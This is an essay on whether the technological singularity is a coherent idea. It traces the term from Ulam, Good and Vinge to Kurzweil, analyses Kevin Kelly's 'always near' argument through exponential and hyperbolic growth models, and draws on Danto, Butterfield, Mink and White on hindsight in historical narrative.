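# Is the Technological Singularity a Meaningful Idea or a Story Told in Hindsight?

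## What a singularity is supposed to be, and two doubts about it

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history when technological change becomes so fast or so novel that earlier patterns of human life or methods of prediction no longer apply. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea after the Second World War, science-fiction writers took it up in the 1980s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, popularized it. Writers disagree over whether it is an event or a period, whether machines or altered human beings will bring it about, and whether anything like it has happened before. A more fundamental doubt is that nothing special lies ahead, because humanity has always been in a singularity that merely speeds up. A second is that history looks like a single accelerating process only in hindsight, to people who leave out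 the accidents and dead ends.

### Where the word comes from

The idea of a singularity is older than the term. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams generalised the rate at which coal extraction doubled into a "Law of Acceleration" and extended it to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about long-term technological change.

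The word "singularity" in this sense comes from a memoir of John von Neumann that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled one conversation about how the acceleration of technology and changes in the way people live gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam gave the conversation only that one sentence, and did not date it or make clear which of the two men chose the word. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that the sentence was already there, in the same words, in a hasty first draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in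 December 1957.

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. At an essential singularity, a function has no limit, finite or infinite. The function 1/*z* has a simpler singularity at zero, where it grows without bound. The function *e*^(1/*z*) has an essential one. It grows without bound if *z* approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks to zero if *z* approaches from the negative side, and in any neighbourhood of zero it comes as close as one likes to every complex value. Nobody can now establish whether the two mathematicians meant the phrase strictly, but if they did, they were picturing behaviour that nobody could extrapolate rather than a quantity that becomes infinite. Ulam did use another term from complex analysis on the next page, where he described von Neumann's political forecasts as "a sort of analytic continuation"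 of his knowledge of history. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known. Ulam thought the forecasts were amazingly good up to 1945 but wrong afterwards, when von Neumann expected another calamity almost at once.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a cause, which Ulam's sentence lacks. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, which it defines as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.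 The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, connected Good's mechanism with the word "singularity". He later said he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his column in *Omni* magazine for January 1983. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his evidence was that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future,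 and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Von Neumann seemed to him to have been thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, progress would only produce a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

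Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity more broadly, as a future period in which technology changes at a pace "so rapid", and with effects "so deep", that people's lives can never go back to what they were. He presents von Neumann as a forerunner who saw that progress is exponential, but Ulam's phrase was "ever accelerating", which covers many kinds of curve. Kurzweil's quotation also omits the words about changes in the mode of human life.

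### Four senses

These writers use "singularity" to mean at least four things. In the narrowest, mathematical sense, it is a point where a formula has no finite value, as in division by zero. Some growth formulas reach such a point at a definite date, but exponential growth (growth at a constant percentage rate) never does. Kurzweil says he does not mean the word in this sense. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though steep enough to "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence.

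That metaphor belongs to a different sense of the word, in which a singularity is a limit to prediction. Vinge held to this sense for decades. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, compared our imagining later events to a flatworm imagining opera, and concluded that long-term planning is impractical in a future that contains a singularity. Kurzweil's version is milder. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, likened the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer cannot see past, but added that seeing past the singularity is difficult rather than impossible. He describes what lies beyond it at length, including the disappearance of any distinction between human and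 machine.

How far ahead someone can predict depends on their abilities, so the limit may move as those abilities improve. Kurzweil expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the transition happens. In 2005 he described the rupture as existing from the standpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity". On his account, enhanced people who go through the singularity might never meet anything they cannot understand, and might see only a few decades of rapid change.

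Good's intelligence explosion is a third kind of thing, a process that either happens or doesn't, regardless of who observes it. It is the most definite of the four senses, but his argument has a gap. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be small or slow. The missing condition, according to Fisher and Severini, is that innovations outpace the bottlenecks that arise in a more complex world. Progress then compounds. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady, and if the bottlenecks grow faster, it stagnates. They cite a 2020 estimate by economists that research productivity was halving roughly every thirteen years. A self-improving machine might reverse that trend, but Good was too confident in saying that it "unquestionably" would lead to an explosion.

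Lastly, a singularity can mean a break in what human life is. This is the plain meaning of Ulam's "human affairs, as we know them", and of Kurzweil's definition, which extends to business models, the life cycle and death. Whether a change counts depends on how large it has to be. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this notion "more vaguely defined" than the older one about superintelligent machines, which seems fair. "So rapid" and "so deep" set no threshold, and the move from foraging to farming would arguably pass any reasonable one.

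### Acceleration with and without a break

The word has so many meanings that it is reasonable to ask whether it names one idea. A group around Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, took up the question in 2009. They held conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich and then edited a volume of essays, *Singularity Hypotheses*, in which a critic answered each contribution. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity, and superintelligence, by which he means minds so far above the human level that IQ scores no longer measure anything. The accounts differ over whether machines or enhanced humans become superintelligent, and mostly describe the first as a danger and the second as salvation. Eden blames much of the public confusion on people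 who mix up these two scenarios.

This finding is useful, but it depends partly on what counts as "careful". Ulam's sentence, which Eden treats as the canonical statement of discontinuity, doesn't mention superintelligence. The accounts also disagree about what accelerates. Eden's own list includes intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy through physical systems, and the spacing of great events in evolution and history.

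Acceleration and discontinuity are also separate claims, and a writer who makes both has to argue for both. According to Eden, writers usually draw an upward-curving graph, project it forward and say that it leads to a discontinuity, but a curve can steepen forever without a break. A break can also come without prior acceleration, for example if somebody built Good's machine after fifty years of unremarkable progress.

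The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden counts among the strongest critics, accepts that change is accelerating but rejects the idea of a break. He measures galaxies, living things, societies and aeroplanes by the rate at which energy flows through them relative to their mass, and finds a single accelerating evolution. He accepts that superintelligence may be the next step, but sees no reason to think that step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". This may well be right on a cosmic scale, but it is less reassuring on a human one, because the earlier steps include the origin of life, and an event that important would still be the largest anyone alive had experienced.

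### Two arguments against it

The continuity argument applies a similar thought to human history. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made it in The Technium, his online book in progress. He argues that humanity has always been inside one accelerating process, so no special moment lies ahead. People in almost any century could have noticed change speeding up and concluded that they would not understand life a few generations later. In a sense they would have been right, since a medieval farmer could hardly have imagined an office job. Yet nobody crossed a threshold between the farm and the office, because each generation grew up with the novelties that would have baffled its great-grandparents. On this view, the apparent barrier is only the limit of what people can foresee, and that limit moves forward as time passes.

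The hindsight argument is that the process looks coherent only in retrospect. Someone who starts from the computer and works backward will find the transistor, the telegraph, the printing press and writing, which form a tidy, accelerating series. Abandoned techniques and forgotten inventions are left out because they do not lead to the computer. The story therefore omits contingency, the dependence of an outcome on events that could easily have gone otherwise. Fisher and Severini make a related complaint, against sceptics as well as believers, that anyone who fits a curve to the whole of history takes for granted the events the curve ought to explain. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, prefers S-shaped curves, which level off. He fitted one to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at about 72 percent of the population. Use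 in the United States has since passed 90 percent. Modis had offered his figure as notional, but the case shows that a good fit to past data guarantees little.

The continuity and hindsight arguments both make the singularity look like an illusion, but they are in tension. The continuity argument is that there is one long accelerating curve and no point on it is special. The hindsight argument casts doubt on the curve itself. If that doubt is justified, then "humanity has always been accelerating" is also a story told afterwards, and the continuity argument loses its premise. Evidence that some measure of growth, chosen without regard to which events later proved important, sped up over thousands of years would therefore support the continuity argument and weaken the hindsight argument. The hindsight argument also leaves more room for a real break in the future, because if the past has no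 single direction, nobody has grounds to say that the next change will be more of the same.

Both arguments leave Good's reasoning largely unaffected, because it rests on a claim about machines and doesn't depend on fitting a curve to history. Vinge's case is more vulnerable. He took the idea of a runaway from Good but based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so doubts about extrapolation apply to his dates but not to the event he predicted.

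### Three ways to fail

A forecast can be false and still perfectly meaningful. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was exactly that. For the idea of a singularity to lack meaning, something else would have to be wrong with it, and there are three candidates:

- It has no definite content. Nobody can say what would have to happen for a singularity to have occurred, or for a date to have passed without one.
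- It is true of every date. If people have always faced a future that they could not foresee, then to announce such a future now is to announce nothing.
- People can apply it only afterwards. Historians might one day agree that a singularity took place, while nobody who lived through it could have known.

The last of these is the mildest. Historians use many meaningful terms that nobody could have applied at the time, such as "Industrial Revolution". But a term that can only be applied in hindsight is no use in a forecast, and Vinge and Kurzweil are forecasting. Vinge came close to conceding this difficulty in his notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He wrote that in a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, and even its beginning and end may be "a matter of debate". He listed Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff.

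The four senses of the word are not equally vulnerable to these doubts. A formula that becomes infinite on a particular date has definite content and singles out one date, though that may only be the date on which the formula stops being usable. A limit to prediction is the sense most likely to be true of every date, and it needs some measure of how far ahead people could see in the past compared with now. A break in human life has the least definite content, and people may recognise it only in retrospect. The intelligence explosion is the least vulnerable, because we can say in advance what it would consist of. But someone would still have to be able to tell that each machine was more intelligent than the last, and Eden lists whether anyone can prove this among the questions his group left open.

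## The argument that the singularity has always been under way

Kelly's version of the continuity argument depends on the shape of a curve. He posted *The Singularity Is Always Near* on The Technium in 2006. When he reposted it in 2026, he added a note calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always seem about to happen. Fortune (2026) reported in July that remarks by Elon Musk and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had drawn fresh attention to the term, which people once associated mostly with science fiction.

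The essay raises four objections to Kurzweil. First, superintelligent machines might not make anyone immortal. Second, people may not be clever enough to start Good's chain of self-improving machines. Kelly points out that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but cannot make a mind cleverer than its own, and humans may be in the same position. This is a serious objection to Good, but it does not bear on whether history has always been accelerating. Third, Kelly claims that nobody can perceive such a transition from within. The fourth objection is mathematical, and it leads him to call the singularity "meaningless".

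The argument starts from Kurzweil's graphs, many of which show exponential growth. On ordinary axes, an exponential curve stays near the bottom of the page and then shoots up near the right-hand edge. The steep part always appears near the date the graph ends, so it doesn't mark the start of anything new. Kelly says a graph drawn in 1800 would have shot up in 1800. The same would have been true when radio was invented or when cities first appeared. The singularity is therefore "near" at every date, and a warning that it is near carries no information.

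Kelly later added a set of graphs from Philip Winston's post *The Singularity is Always Steep*. In the first, progress becomes vertical thirty years ahead. Winston then extends the curve ten years at a time and redraws it to fit the page. Each time, the stretch that was vertical flattens, and a new vertical stretch appears at the edge. Altman described the same effect in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the curve of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but that it is one smooth curve.

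### The same picture from every date

To see how far this argument holds, suppose an economy's output is 100 in 1800 and grows by 2 percent every year, doubling about every 35 years.

| Observer's date | Output a century earlier | Output now | Output a century later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 14 | 100 | 724 |
| 1900 | 100 | 724 | 5,248 |
| 2000 | 724 | 5,248 | 38,023 |

All three observers find that output has grown a little more than sevenfold over the past century and will do so again in the next. If each graphs the previous 500 years, the last century takes up a fifth of the width and 86 percent of the height, whatever the year. Moving a century along the curve multiplies every value by 7.24, which changes only the labels on the vertical axis.

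So Kelly is right that the steep part of an exponential curve is an effect of where the observer stands. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that exponential growth is very common in nature and society, and that a quantity isn't special merely because it grows that way. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on Felten's post, added that people mostly notice proportional rather than absolute change. If so, the people in the example might not feel that things were speeding up.

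But Kelly also writes, falsely, that an exponential has an infinite slope wherever the graph ends. In the example, each year's increase is 2 percent of the current level, which is always finite. Winston's last graph has a logarithmic vertical scale, which turns the curve into a straight line with no steep part. Kelly concludes from it that every point on an exponential is a singularity, but the better conclusion is that no point is one and that exponential growth alone is no reason to expect one.

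Kelly also confuses two kinds of graph when he says that an exponential is straight on a log-log graph, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. It is straight on a semi-log graph, where the vertical scale is logarithmic and time is evenly spaced. If *y* = *A*·*e*^(*kt*), then ln *y* = ln *A* + *kt*, which rises by the same amount every year. Straight lines on a log-log graph are power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of economic growth since 10,000 BCE, plots the same data both ways. When he spaces 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before a chosen date equally along the horizontal axis, the straight line that represented exponential growth becomes a curve.

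The slip matters because Kelly goes on to say that any function on a log-log graph will show a singularity at time zero, meaning now. But the 2 percent curve flattens out on a log-log graph of years before the present, because its level was 14 percent of today's a hundred years ago, 82 percent ten years ago and 98 percent one year ago. A quantity does rise towards infinity at time zero on such a graph if it grows in inverse proportion to the time left before that date. Kelly's complaint is legitimate against Kurzweil's chart of major events, which counts time back from the present and so assumes a date for the singularity instead of finding one.

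### Thresholds on a smooth curve

A smooth curve can still cross a fixed line on a particular date, just as water that warms steadily boils at a definite moment. In the example, output passes 10,000 in 2032. Observers in 1800, 1900 and 2000 would place that event 232, 132 and 32 years ahead, so they would all name the same year. Whether anything important happens in 2032 depends on why 10,000 matters, which nobody can learn from the curve.

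Kurzweil's forecast is partly of this kind. As Kelly explains, Kurzweil compares the processing power of computers with that of the human brain and works out when computers will overtake the brain. Kelly calls the comparison "very crude", and he may be right, but its crudeness doesn't depend on the observer's viewpoint.

A reader of the 2026 posting made much the same objection. He wrote that the argument works for smooth exponentials, but that a phase transition such as freezing reorganises the parts of a system and can happen while the underlying variable changes smoothly. Kelly replied that the reader was right and that he had conflated a phase transition with an intelligence explosion. He added that a phase transition could come "any day now". With this concession, his argument still works against people who infer a singularity from the steepness of a graph, but not against those who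 expect a qualitative change for some other reason.

The continuity of the process does not settle the question either. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, accepts most of what Kelly says about the past. Erden argues that a technological singularity would continue a rise in complexity and capability that began with evolution, because living things and inventors both build new abilities by reusing and recombining old ones. Yet Erden still treats the singularity as a real prospect, defining it as a period when major breakthroughs come so quickly that they change the human condition within a timeframe relevant to one person's life. Erden thus measures change against the human lifespan, which is independent of the curve. If breakthroughs keep coming faster while lifespans stay roughly the same, some generation will be the first to live through many of them, even though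 the process has been continuous.

Altman's essay also needs a yardstick of this sort. It describes one smooth curve but also says that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Nobody could locate an event horizon or a takeoff from the shape of an exponential. Altman gives another reason: people now use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls an early form of machines improving themselves. That argument is about a mechanism, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how smooth the curve is.

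### Growth with a date built in

Kelly's argument assumes that growth is exponential. Felten thought this was safe to assume because he knew of virtually nothing that grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano objected in a comment that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. If he is right about the data, the mathematics of exponential growth does not apply to those measures.

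In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached. Let *y* be the level and *g* its growth rate, and suppose that

*g* = *s*·*y*^*B*

where *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is always *s* and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. The growth rate is the rate of increase divided by the level, so

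d*y*/d*t* = *s*·*y*^(1 + *B*).

Now take an observer at date *t*₀, when the level is *y*₀. Dividing both sides by *y*^(1 + *B*) and integrating from *t*₀ to a later date *t* gives

*y*^(−*B*) = *y*₀^(−*B*) − *B*·*s*·(*t* − *t*₀).

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero. It does so at the date

*T* = *t*₀ + 1/(*B*·*s*·*y*₀^*B*),

and when *y*^(−*B*) is zero, *y* is infinite. This date is the finite-time singularity. Written in terms of *T*, the whole curve is

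*y* = [*B*·*s*·(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*).

The calculation of *T* uses the observer's own date and level, but everyone on the curve gets the same answer. Someone who makes the calculation later starts from a higher level, and the time left is shorter by exactly the number of years that have passed. The time left is 1/(*B*·*g*), where *g* is the growth rate at the time, equal to *s*·*y*₀^*B*. If *B* is 1, an economy that grows at 0.4 percent a year in 1800 has 250 years left. By 1900 it grows at 0.67 percent and has 150 years left, and by 2000 it grows at 2 percent and has 50 years left, so observers at all three dates calculate that *T* is 2050.

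Kelly's argument therefore fails for hyperbolic growth. Franklin's graph would have shown a singularity in 2050, not in 1800. In 2000, this economy and the exponential one both grow at 2 percent, so telling them apart requires knowing whether growth used to be slower. The date of the singularity also depends heavily on *B*. If *B* were 0.1 instead of 1, an economy growing at 2 percent would have 500 years left.

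Part of Kelly's case still holds, because a hyperbola, like an exponential, has no takeoff point. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point against attempts to date a switch from slow growth to fast. The growth rate on a hyperbola rises gradually along its whole length, so any date for such a switch is arbitrary, and the only special date is at the end, where the curve goes to infinity.

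### Whether the date moves

The same reasoning works for events. A hypothetical list of great inventions might have the dates 3080 BCE, 520 BCE, 760, 1400 and 1720 (ignoring the missing year zero). The gaps are 2,560, 1,280, 640 and 320 years, each half the one before. If the pattern continued, the next gaps would be 160, 80 and 40 years, and so on, and all the gaps after 1720 would add up to 320 years. An observer in 1720 who noticed the pattern would therefore extrapolate to 2040. An observer in 1400 would add 640 years and an observer in 2000 would add 40, and both would arrive at the same date.

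One could test Kelly's explanation by cutting off the data at several past dates, extrapolating from each, and comparing the predicted dates of the singularity. If the predictions cluster around one year, the convergence is real and Kelly's explanation is wrong. If the singularity was fifty years away in 1800 and still fifty years away in 1900, he is probably right that it is an artefact of the observer's viewpoint.

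*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a half-joking article that extrapolated world population to infinity on 13 November 2026, included an early form of this test. It said that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrink as the observer gets closer to the date, as they should in a real convergence, though the article does not print the calculations. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) misreads this passage as saying that Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time and Napoleon 30 years after his, which would put the dates around 1100 and in the 1830s or 1840s. That would be a moving singularity of the kind Kelly describes, nearly the opposite of what *Doomsday* claimed.

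Growth can also be faster than exponential without implying a date at which it becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the example of a quantity *A* that increases at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*. Its growth rate rises exponentially, and the quantity itself grows doubly exponentially, which eventually outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose that the growth rate is 0.04 percent in 1800 and itself rises by 2 percent a year. Someone who mistakes the curve for a hyperbola might estimate the time left by dividing the growth rate by its yearly increase, a method that works for a hyperbola. Here it gives about fifty years, whatever year the estimate is made.

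| Kind of growth | Seen from 1800 | Seen from 1900 | Seen from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Rate 2%, no date | Rate 2%, no date | Rate 2%, no date |
| Hyperbolic, with *B* = 1 | Rate 0.4%, date 2050 | Rate 0.67%, date 2050 | Rate 2%, date 2050 |
| Doubly exponential, mistaken for hyperbolic | Rate 0.04%, date about 1850 | Rate 0.29%, date about 1950 | Rate 2.1%, date about 2050 |

Kelly's phrase "a traveling mirage" fits doubly exponential growth better than it fits his own example, exponential growth, which gives no date for a singularity. Under doubly exponential growth, people in every generation would see the growth rate rising and could calculate a singularity within a lifetime, and they would all be wrong. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this law to a hyperbolic one because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. If Kurzweil is right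 about the law, then Kelly is right that the steepness of the curve marks no special date, and Kurzweil has to base his forecast on a threshold.

The test needs a long record, because different patterns can start out alike. If the later gaps between inventions were a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first gap, the list would begin with the same three dates as before, 3080 BCE, 520 BCE and 760. An observer in 760 who assumed that the gaps would keep halving would again predict a singularity in 2040. But the next invention would come in 1613 instead of 1400, and the observer would have to move the prediction to about 2467. Gaps that shrink in this way add up to an infinite time, so this pattern never reaches a singularity.

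Errors in the data also move the estimate. Bellina and colleagues warn that a fitted date can shift substantially with the choice of the last observation, and they consider a reliable estimate almost impossible. A shift alone does not prove Kelly right, because noise should move the date sometimes earlier and sometimes later, while a mirage recedes by about a year every year. A harder problem is that the observer in 1720 has to use a list of events that somebody could have drawn up in 1720. Cutting short a list chosen by a modern author does not recreate what earlier people would have seen.

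### What an infinite value means

Nothing becomes infinite even on a date that passes the test. In the made-up series, the seventeenth gap after 1720 would last less than a day, and infinitely many inventions would have to follow before the end of 2040. The pattern would have to break before then. Suppose people need at least five years after each invention to build and test the next. The inventions would then come in 1880, 1960, 2000, 2020, 2030 and 2035, and every five years after that, so 2040 would have one invention, as would 2045.

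Ord reaches a similar conclusion about self-improving machines. He describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In this model, the gaps halve because the researchers speed up, and the date of the singularity follows from that mechanism. But Ord shows that the time for each round of improvement must shrink towards zero, fast enough for all the rounds to fit into a finite period. If each round takes at least some minimum time, there is no singularity, however large the improvement per round. He thinks it highly unlikely that the time can come arbitrarily close to zero, since training a system or making a chip takes a while. Growth could still be faster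 than exponential for a long stretch.

Few people who use these formulas believe that growth will actually become infinite. Erden calls endless acceleration a conceptual idealisation, and Roodman calls it a paradox that good models of the past project an impossible future. They disagree about what the date when the formulas reach infinity means. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, take it as the sign of an abrupt transition to a new regime. Bellina and colleagues argue that the simple formulas leave out scarce resources and other external limits, which would actually cause a change, so the date is practically unrelated to any slowdown.

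Ord's view seems the most sensible. Physicists often treat an infinite value as a sign that a model has stopped applying, and he suggests reading *T* as a date before which some factor missing from the model must take over. Von Foerster's formula failed decades before its *T*. Roodman notes that population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. The equation didn't indicate when this slowdown would start or what would cause it.

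## Whether historical narrative finds a direction in the past or supplies one

An observer in 1720 who wanted to extrapolate from a list of great inventions would first have had to know which inventions were great. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine had been working in English mines for eight years, and a modern list would probably include it. But in 1720 it was a large pump that burned a lot of coal. It would be on the modern list because of the factories and railways that came later, which nobody could have foreseen by studying the pump more closely.

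The hindsight argument starts from the fact that an event's importance depends on later events. The American philosopher Arthur Danto gave the classic analysis of this dependence in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). Lorenz, Berger and Brauch write in *Narrativity and Historical Writing* that Danto's book was the first to make narrative an explicit philosophical issue about history.

### What nobody could have written in 1618

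Danto's best-known example of what he called a narrative sentence is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." It describes an event in 1618 but also refers to the peace of 1648, since the war is named for how long it lasted. Van den Akker's *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), a short book on what readers learn from historians' stories, quotes Danto's definition of narrative sentences as those that refer to at least two events separated in time but describe only the earliest. "Jones was planting a prize-winning rose" is another example, because the prize came after the planting. Narrative sentences can look just like ordinary ones. A bystander in 1618 could have seen that a war was beginning, but nobody could have seen that it was the Thirty Years War.

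Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler to show that the problem is not a lack of information. The Chronicler knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, including people's thoughts, and writes it all down immediately. In 1618 the Chronicler records how Protestant nobles threw the emperor's officials out of a castle window in Prague, and what each of them was thinking. The record is complete and accurate, but it does not contain the sentence about the Thirty Years War. The American philosopher Louis Mink later objected that the idea of the Chronicler makes no sense because it assumes the past is a single fixed stock of facts. Van den Akker replies that Danto needed to assume only a very good witness, which is harmless.

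Somebody in 1618 could still have correctly predicted a war of thirty years, but the evidence for a prediction differs from the evidence for a historical statement. A forecaster in 1618 would have pointed to alliances and armies, whereas a historian can point to the treaties of 1648. As Danto put it, "Footprints exist after, not before the event they testify to." People can also call a prediction correct only after the outcome. This limit does not depend on faulty memory, unlike hindsight bias, which *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event.

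"The Industrial Revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain" has the same structure as Danto's example. A Chronicler in 1712 could have recorded how much water Newcomen's engine lifted, how much coal it burned and what the mine's owner hoped to save. Whether an industrial revolution was beginning depended on what people did over the next hundred years. If they had never used steam for anything but draining mines, every entry for 1712 would be the same, but nobody would now treat the engine as the start of a revolution.

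*What did Danto show?*, a 2026 paper, explains that the Chronicler's record lacks two things. One is the outcome, which may not yet be settled. When a population of animals splits in two, nobody can say whether a new species is forming, because that depends on what happens over many generations. The other is the concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, but did not notice the scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin wrote in 1842 that a burnt-down house did not tell its story more plainly than that valley. A Chronicler in 1712 would have lacked both, since the outcome was open and the phrase "industrial revolution" came into use only in the nineteenth century.

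Some statements about the singularity, such as Altman's 2025 remark that "the takeoff has started," are narrative sentences in the present tense. If progress in AI stalls for good in a few years, no takeoff started in 2025, however things looked from inside the industry. Altman's supporting claim, that people already use AI to speed up AI research, is an ordinary one that a witness could check on the day he made it, and it can be true even if his conclusion turns out to be false.

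Danto's larger target was the systems that claim to know the direction of history as a whole, including its future. *Danto's Dialectic* describes his book as an attempt to show that the idea of such a system is incoherent, because it requires historical knowledge that violates the conditions for having any. A historian explains what an event meant by referring to later events, but the builder of such a system refers to later events that have not happened. Kurzweil's six epochs, which run from the first atoms to a merger of human and machine intelligence and beyond, are open to this objection. He presents brains and tools as steps towards the merger, but if the merger never happens, they were not steps towards it. Simon, in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, counts the singularity among changes that do not develop out of earlier states of affairs. If he is right, it could not complete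 such a story even if it happened. Danto's objection does not apply to a plain forecast that computing will cost a tenth as much in ten years, because that forecast gives no meaning to past events.

### Histories that lead up to the present

A generation before Danto, the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield criticised the way his colleagues used their knowledge of how events turned out. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), he attacked the tendency to praise successful revolutions and to tell "a story which is the ratification if not the glorification of the present". The Whigs were the English party that favoured Parliament over the crown. According to an article from the American Historical Association, Butterfield's particular targets were grand narratives about the growth of personal liberty and parliamentary authority. The book was required reading for most graduate students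 of history for about twenty-five years after the Second World War.

Butterfield's main example was religious liberty. He thought toleration came out of a conflict between Protestants and Catholics that each side wanted to win and neither could. Luther and Calvin had no more wish for general toleration than the popes did. But a Whig historian who values religious liberty looks through the sixteenth century for people who resemble modern liberals, and credits the Protestants. The origins of toleration would look like a tangled network on a diagram, and the Whig historian draws a straight line through it and mistakes that line for the course of events.

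Herbert Butterfield thought that history becomes more Whiggish the more a historian abridges it, because the complications are cut first. A one-page graph of all human history is an extreme abridgement. The series of inventions leading to the computer is the same kind of line as the one Whig historians drew from Luther to religious toleration.

Butterfield failed to follow his own advice. Jardine (2003) points out in *Whigs and Stories* that Butterfield declared in *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949) that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything" since the rise of Christianity. He probably could not have avoided some judgement of this sort, because a historian with no opinion about what mattered afterwards would have no reason to write about Galileo's telescopes rather than his lodgers. Butterfield's criticism therefore applies better to historians who hide the collisions and failures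 than to those who merely know how things turned out.

### Plot as something the historian brings

Butterfield expected detailed research to correct the fault. Mink and another American theorist, Hayden White, thought that it came from the narrative form itself and that research could not remove it.

Louis Mink wrote that "stories are not lived but told." In his view, a life has no beginnings, middles or ends like those of a plot, and hopes are unfulfilled, battles decisive or ideas seminal only in a retrospective story. *Louis Mink, "postmodernism", and the vocation of historiography* (2010) describes him as an influential defender, from about 1970, of the view that historical narratives are imaginative constructions and do not represent the past as it actually was. Mink did not deny that there are facts. *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument* (Mink, 1978) observes that James Joyce's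 *Ulysses* contains plenty of them, such as a horse called Throwaway winning the Gold Cup in June 1904. These do not make the novel a history. A historian claims that the whole arrangement is true, as well as each statement in it, and Mink could find no accepted way to test the arrangement. Similarly, someone could get every date right in a list of inventions and still have no proof that the list shows what they claim.

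White took a harder line in a 1980 essay in Critical Inquiry, where he compared modern histories with medieval annals, including a set from the monastery of Saint Gall. The annalist listed the years in a column and left many of them blank. Beside 709 he wrote that the winter was hard, beside 712 that there were floods, and beside 732 that Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday. The annals don't connect one event to another, and they have no conclusion. White suggested that people experience reality more like this than as a well-made story, and he said the belief that real events have the shape of a story comes from wishes and daydreams.

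In *Metahistory* (1973), Hayden White argued that a historian can tell the same events as a romance, a tragedy, a comedy or a satire, and that the evidence does not determine the choice. Writing on the singularity partly supports his view, since the hopeful and fearful accounts that Eden compared rely on much the same rising curves, which do not show whether the outcome will be good or bad.

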